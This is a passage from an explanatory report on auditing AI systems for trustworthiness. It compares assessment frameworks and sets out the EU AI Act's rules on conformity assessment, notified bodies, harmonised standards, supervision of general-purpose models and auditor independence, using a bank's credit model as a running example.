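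The assessor then classes the remaining risk in each dimension as negligible, non-negligible but acceptable, or unacceptable. A single unacceptable risk rules out the verdict "trustworthy". If all the remaining risks are negligible, the verdict is positive. If some are non-negligible but none are unacceptable, the developer has to show plausibly that they are unavoidable because of conflicts between dimensions. The bank would probably fail here, because better data on group B would shrink the fairness gap without approving more defaulters, which makes the gap avoidable. This rule is better than an average, but it depends heavily on what the assessor considers acceptable. The catalogue has no dimension for societal and environmental well-being, and it treats accountability mainly as a matter of documentation and internal governance.

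Z-Inspection, led by the computer scientist Roberto Zicari, relies on discussion. A team of technical, legal, ethical and subject experts works through realistic scenarios with the people involved, identifies problems and tensions, and maps them to the seven requirements. The team then writes a report with recommendations but no score. One early case was a Danish system that listens to emergency calls and alerts dispatchers to a possible cardiac arrest. It recognised more cardiac arrests than dispatchers did in recordings of past calls, but in a randomised trial its alerts didn't significantly improve the dispatchers' recognition. Discussion among experts and users is well suited to exploring why a system that performs well in tests may not help the people using it. But another team might find different problems, and requirements that nobody on the team knows well are likely to get less attention.

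capAI, which researchers at Oxford and Bologna published in 2022, follows a system from design to retirement. The organisation answers questions at each stage, and the procedure yields an internal review protocol, a summary datasheet for the EU's database and an optional scorecard for the public. Because capAI is organised by stage, a reader can't easily see whether it neglects one of the seven requirements. It was also a response to the draft AI Act, so anyone who uses it now has to update it.

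VDE SPEC 90012, a 2022 specification from a German engineering association, gives an AI system a label like the energy label on a fridge, with a separate grade for each value, such as transparency, privacy or fairness. It breaks each value into criteria, indicators and observable facts, then combines the results into a grade. The scores and the rules for combining them are fixed, so two assessors with the same facts should reach the same grades. But the rules are the same whatever the system is for, and the grades describe the system's compliance with the values, not the risk it poses. The label has no separate grade for human oversight or well-being.

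COMPL-AI, built by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI, replaces the questionnaire with measurements of language models. According to *VERA* (2026), it translates six groups of principles into 18 technical requirements and has benchmarks for 12 of them. Its developers stress that it isn't official auditing software. In the first round, in 2024, the team ran about 27 benchmarks on 12 models and found that none of the models fully complied with the Act as the team interpreted it (*AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation*, 2024). INSAIT later reported that smaller models distilled from DeepSeek did well at limiting toxic content but poorly on cybersecurity and bias.

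COMPL-AI has no technical requirement for human agency, and copyright and user privacy remain hard to benchmark. The *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) paper acknowledges that providers might show better compliance using information that only they hold. COMPL-AI also tests a model in isolation, so its results don't cover the instructions, customer data and staff that are part of the bank's chatbot system.

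| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Thin or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Risk analysis, documents and tests | Reasoned verdict | Well-being, accountability |
| Z-Inspection | Scenarios and expert discussion | Problems, tensions and advice | Whatever the team knows least about |
| capAI | Answers for each stage of the system's life | Protocol, datasheet and scorecard | Hard to tell by requirement |
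| VDE SPEC 90012 | Observable facts with fixed scores | A grade for each value | Oversight and well-being |
| COMPL-AI | A language model's answers to benchmarks | Scores and a public ranking | Human agency, accountability, parts of privacy |

There is little evidence on whether systems that do well under any of these methods cause less harm. Görge, Haedecke and colleagues (2025) write in *Symposium on Scaling AI Assessments*, the proceedings of a 2024 conference, that no definitive procedure for AI quality assurance exists yet and that research applying the frameworks to different cases is still pending. Two of the four editors also worked on the Fraunhofer catalogue, so they had little reason to understate its success.

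For the bank, the Fraunhofer catalogue is the best starting point because it produces a verdict without letting one dimension offset another. The auditor would have to add well-being and accountability, and could also hold discussions with affected people, as Z-Inspection does, to look for risks the bank has missed.

### Who may set weights and thresholds?

The case for experts is that they know what is achievable and how to measure it. A statistician can show the bank that a group of 40 is too small for a certain threshold, and a lending specialist knows which errors are expensive. Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argue that audit tools need grading schemes adapted to the use case, which general laws can hardly provide. But expertise doesn't settle how many wrongly refused applicants are as bad as one default. *AURA* (2025),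 a framework for AI agents, gives an example split of 50% for universal factors, 40% for factors specific to the field and 10% for factors specific to the action. These numbers are a reasonable illustration but shouldn't be treated as a finding.

Legislators can claim a legitimacy that experts lack, and their rules bind competitors equally. AlgorithmWatch's comment on the draft Guidelines, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, argues that some bias is unavoidable in statistical decisions, so policymakers must choose deliberately, and if possible with public legitimation, which biases to accept. But legislators tend to avoid such choices. The AI Act requires "appropriate" accuracy, and *AI Risk Assessment*, by Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, criticises it for sorting systems into risk categories without a clear method of assessment. The results on robustness also suggest that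 a number fixed in law could be out of date within a few years.

The people affected bear the consequences and may notice harms that nobody else thought to score. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for example, objected that the fraud model was disproportionate, which no error rate would have shown. But affected people disagree with one another: a refused applicant wants a lower threshold for approval, while a borrower who pays for other people's defaults through higher interest may want a higher one. Small groups can also be outvoted on how well they are protected.

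These arguments support having different people make different decisions. Legislators should set the minimum levels that protect basic rights, since neither a bank nor a majority of its customers should be able to bargain those rights away. Above these levels, affected people should have a say in which trade-offs the bank makes, and experts should work out the downsides of each option. The bank must finalize the resulting criteria before the audit, and the auditor shouldn't set criteria for a system they will judge.

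The auditor can also check whether a disagreement about weights changes the verdict. If affected people want fairness to carry 40% of the total and the bank wants 10%, the average is 0.71 with the first weight and 0.86 with the second, and the verdict changes from pass to fail at 21%. The audit report should give that figure so readers can see how much the pass depends on the bank's choice. If the law set a minimum fairness score of 0.7, the model would fail under any weights.

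## Who audits, and what EU law requires

The bank doesn't need an outside auditor's approval to use its credit model, and it still won't when the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, because providers check their own systems for credit scoring and most other high-risk uses. Outside checks apply mainly to biometric systems and some regulated products. The European Commission can examine general-purpose models itself.

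### Which requirements are binding

The table below matches the seven requirements with articles of the AI Act, which isn't organised by them. It uses the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke. "In whole" means that each part of a requirement has a binding rule for high-risk systems, even if the rule doesn't set a level to meet.

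| Requirement | Main provisions | Binding? | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Articles 14 and 26 on oversight; Article 5 on manipulation | In part | Over-reliance and emotional attachment |
| Technical robustness and safety | Articles 9 and 15 | In whole | |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10 on data | In part | Most of privacy, which the GDPR covers |
| Transparency | Articles 12, 13, 50 and 86 | In whole | |
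| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10 on bias; Article 16 on accessibility | In part | Participation of affected people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Article 26 on informing workers; Article 27 on fundamental rights; Article 53 on the energy use of general-purpose models | Society: in part. Environment: not at all for high-risk systems | Emissions, job losses, effects on democracy |
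| Accountability | Articles 17, 72, 73 and 85 | In part | Outside audits of most systems; compensation |

Article 95 leaves many of the gaps to voluntary codes of conduct. The Commission's AI Office and the member states are supposed to encourage these codes, which can cover environmental sustainability, inclusive design, the protection of vulnerable people and other elements of the Guidelines. Companies can write the codes themselves, with or without help from outside groups.

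The codes should have clear objectives and performance indicators, so an auditor can check them. If the bank signed a code that limits its chatbot to 2 Wh per resolved enquiry, the auditor could compare that limit with the meter readings. The AI Act has no penalty for exceeding the limit, but if the bank advertises a firm commitment and breaks it, it may be misleading customers under EU consumer law. A bank that signs nothing avoids this risk, which is a weakness of relying on voluntary codes for environmental and wider societal goals.

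### How a provider checks its own system

A conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. If the bank developed its credit model itself, it does the following:

1. Classify the system. A provider may conclude that a system in a high-risk category poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt, but it has to document this and register the system. The bank can't use the exemption because its model profiles people.
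2. Write the technical documentation, which covers the design, the data, the test results and the arrangements for oversight.
3. Check that the quality management system complies with Article 17, that the documentation shows compliance with the Act's requirements, and that development and monitoring match the documentation.
4. Sign a declaration of conformity, add the CE marking and register the system in an EU database.
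5. Repeat the assessment after any substantial modification.

The third step is called internal control. Banks have less to do at this step than other companies because following EU banking governance rules satisfies most of Article 17. They must still meet its requirements on risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting.

No authority approves the result before release. The bank keeps the documents for ten years, and the market surveillance authority, usually its financial supervisor, can ask for them. A declaration of conformity is therefore a claim by the bank that may never be examined. If the people who carry out the third step also built the model and can't delay its release, they haven't really audited it.

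### When a notified body has to check

A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess whether products or systems comply with EU law. Annex III of the AI Act lists uses of AI such as credit scoring, hiring and biometrics. The amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, confirms that among these uses, only biometric systems can need assessment by a notified body.

| High-risk system | Who checks it before release |
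|---|---|
| Credit scoring, hiring, education and the other non-biometric uses in Annex III | The provider |
| Biometric systems that fully follow harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric systems where such standards are missing or the provider follows them only in part | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires |

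If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the biometric system, the market surveillance authority takes the place of the notified body.

For regulated products, the AI requirements become part of the existing product assessment. Some product laws let manufacturers avoid an outside check by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, they can avoid that check only if they also follow standards (or the Commission's own specifications) that cover all the AI requirements. Machinery now has a separate route, because the 2026 amendments moved most of its AI rules into the machinery law.

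A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years for systems in Annex III and up to five for products. The body must keep checking the provider's quality management during that time.

The number of notified bodies under the AI Act is unclear. The Commission must publish a list, but the amending regulation gives no total and describes the national frameworks for conformity assessment as delayed, so there are probably few. For now, bodies that already assess products under other EU laws may also assess the AI in them, if somebody has checked their independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A body that applies on the last day will have about six months to be designated before the rules for products apply.

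### New dates and missing standards

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for AI in regulated products. The dates are now 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Union attributes the delay to late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities.

Systems already in use get a further exemption. If the bank puts its model into service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply only once it significantly changes the design. The amending regulation doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as one. The exemption gives the bank a reason to release a model early and leave it unchanged, even though a credit model becomes less accurate as borrowers' behaviour changes. An auditor should ask when the bank first used the model and what it has changed since.

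A provider that follows a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its system meets the duties the standard covers. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for AI standards in May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

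By October 2025 work on the standards was so late that CEN and CENELEC asked for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gives the end of 2026 as the target for the set. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first finished standard in July, and Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it takes legal effect on 14 October.

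| Subject | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Harmonised standard since October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Draft, sent to CEN's members for comment in May 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness | Early work; DIN gives August 2026 as the start |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Not yet harmonised in October 2026 |
| Bias | Not yet harmonised in October 2026 |
| Data quality | Not yet harmonised in October 2026 |

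EN 18286 took about 11 weeks to go from publication to the Official Journal. At that pace, a standard published in mid-September 2027 would gain legal effect just as the rules for Annex III start to apply, leaving providers no time to use it. They would still have to comply with the Act and justify their own methods and thresholds.

The delay also affects who checks AI systems. If the rules applied today, every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body to check it, because the standards that would let providers check their own systems are incomplete.

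The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that it had no plans to replace the missing standards with its own specifications, though it might issue guidance. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It had already rejected the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 as a substitute for a European standard on quality management, because ISO/IEC 42001 has a different concept of risk and a different overall aim.

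### Who writes the standards?

The bank's auditor will often have to take criteria from these standards, so it matters who writes them. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, drafts them. The working documents are confidential, and under the code of conduct, participants who use information from the meetings may not reveal each other's identity or affiliation without consent. The committee's online platform shows which national standards body appointed an expert, but not the expert's employer.

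Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about this in July 2025. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and other large companies are deeply involved in writing "permissive, light-weight standards", and that civil society is outnumbered and underfunded. The group wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and have consultants name their clients.

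The European Commission cited a survey started in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. It also said standards need technical knowledge from industry. The Commission funds consumer, environmental, trade union and small-business groups to take part in standard-setting in general. One of them, the consumer group ANEC, receives about €1.37 million a year on average.

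Both sides could be right. A head count doesn't show who has time to draft the text and attend every meeting, and some "independent" experts may be consultants with industry clients. Outsiders can't check this unless the experts' affiliations are public.

The Commission is in a stronger position on its own supervision. Seven officials follow the committee's work as observers without a vote. Before a standard gains legal effect, the Commission checks that it leaves no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests are reproducible. Those are good criteria for auditors, but the Commission can only reject a weak standard because it can't rewrite the technical content.

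The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to get the bodies to work more openly, and publicised this request two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

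The Commission argues that a draft isn't part of EU law, so the public's right to see harmonised standards, which the Court of Justice recognised in 2024, begins only once they are cited in the Official Journal. That may be correct, but by then the committee has already made its choices. Anyone can comment on the draft during a public enquiry, but this doesn't reveal who argued for a lenient test or whom they worked for. Publishing members' affiliations would help and needn't expose anyone's technical contributions. The Commission has also proposed a new general law on standardisation, which the industry group OpenForum Europe welcomed in October (Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*).

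### General-purpose models

The language model behind the bank's chatbot has a different supervisor, the Commission. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models. It can request documents and, if they aren't enough to assess compliance, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, especially after a warning from its scientific panel. In the Act, systemic risks are large-scale risks from the most capable models.

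To evaluate a model, the Commission can appoint independent experts and demand access through an interface or other technical means, including the source code. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, it can require the provider to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 2026 amendments also put the AI Office in charge of supervising many systems built on these models. It supervises a system if the same company or group made both the system and the model, with exceptions including some systems from financial institutions. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office can enter business premises and examine records and data. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to step in, and the Office must answer within four months.

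The bank built its chatbot on another company's model, so the Commission can evaluate the model while a national authority supervises the chatbot. If a fault could come from either the model or the chatbot, neither authority sees the whole system unless they cooperate.

For ChatGPT, the AI Office is supposed to start with the risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act. This avoids duplicate work, but those audits mostly check procedures, so the AI Office should still run its own tests even when an auditor's opinion is positive.

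The Code of Practice for general-purpose models adds outside evaluations for companies that have signed its safety and security chapter and whose models carry systemic risk. Besides testing a model themselves, these companies must have qualified independent evaluators test it for each such risk. They are exempt if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process, or if they search early but can't find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

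A company can abuse the second exception by offering so little time, money or access that nobody qualified wants the job. Anyone checking compliance should ask to see the terms the company offered.

The Code also requires companies to give enough outside evaluators free access after release, including to versions with few safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. METR had less protection when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have vetoed the review.

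### Pay, access, liability and training

The audited company usually pays the auditor. Platforms pay for their own audits under the Digital Services Act, and providers pay notified bodies. A notified body must not help design the systems it assesses or do consulting that threatens its independence. But a provider can normally choose which body to hire, so a body known for strictness may lose customers.

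An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much an auditor's independence can matter. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) studied factories that had to pay for pollution audits. Under the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, the auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

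The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Air pollution is also easier to remeasure than fairness, so a false pollution reading is more likely to be caught. Auditors of AI may therefore have even more freedom to please their clients.

In one case under the AI Act, the provider pays for an outside assessment but doesn't choose the assessor. Under the European Union's amending regulation, if a system supervised by the AI Office needs such an assessment, the Commission assigns it to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays the body directly, but the Commission can end the arrangement immediately if the work is poor. This resembles the reform in Gujarat, although it will cover few systems.

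Notified bodies get better access than most other auditors. They get full access to the training and test data, can demand further evidence and can run their own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. They can also examine the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable methods have failed. An auditor whom the bank hires voluntarily gets only the access the contract allows. The contract should therefore guarantee access to raw data and staff, and let the auditor publicly report any refusal to provide it.

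The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes responsibility for them. Whether a person harmed by a certified system can claim against the notified body depends largely on national law. The leading example comes from medical devices, where the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while the notified body TÜV Rheinland was checking its quality system. In the *Schmitt* case (2017), the Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test the implants or inspect business records, but had to act on signs that a device might not comply with the rules. A French court later found TÜV Rheinland negligent.

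The liability of other AI auditors depends mostly on their contracts, which often protect the client but not the people the system affects. Auditors who face too little liability have less reason to be careful, but too much may make them refuse to commit to a conclusion, as some appear to have done under the Digital Services Act.

AI auditors have no general licence like the one for financial auditors. In 2025, ISACA introduced a certificate in AI auditing for people who already have an audit qualification. ISO/IEC 42006, a standard from the same year, sets competence requirements for organisations that certify AI management systems. The 2026 amendments introduce codes for products, biometric uses and types of AI technology, so that each notified body's designation covers only systems it is competent to assess. No single course is likely to prepare one person to test a differential privacy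 claim, interview loan officers and judge indirect discrimination, so an audit of all seven requirements needs a team.

### Self-assessment or independent audit?

Supporters of self-assessment can cite the delays in certifying medical devices. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to meet its new rules, partly because notified bodies couldn't handle the number of applications. AI systems could face similar delays. If 3,000 high-risk systems needed a check and ten notified bodies could each assess 60 a year, the last provider would wait five years. In the meantime, providers might postpone repairs that would require a new assessment.

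A provider's own staff also know the system better than outsiders do and can test every version. For example, it would have been hard for an outsider to organise Anthropic's search of its transcripts for security incidents. Outside auditors can do poor work too, as some of New York's bias audits showed.

But a provider that checks itself decides what to look for and when to stop. METR found flaws in Anthropic's own risk assessments, and New York's state auditors found potential violations that the city agency had missed. These examples involve too few organisations to show how often self-assessments go wrong. But the Gujarat experiment is strong evidence that auditors report more honestly when the audited company doesn't control them.

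The best arrangement is probably for every provider to assess its own systems and for the authorities to send independent auditors to a random sample of them. If an authority picked 5% of systems each year, the bank's model would have a 23% chance ($1-0.95^5$) of at least one outside audit within five years. The authority could add any system with a serious incident or many complaints. It should choose the auditors and pay them from a levy on all providers, so that auditors don't lose a client by writing a critical report. The AI Act doesn't require this, but the bank's supervisor will already have the power to demand documents and, under certain conditions, have the model tested. The supervisor could start with the credit models that have the most rejected applicants.
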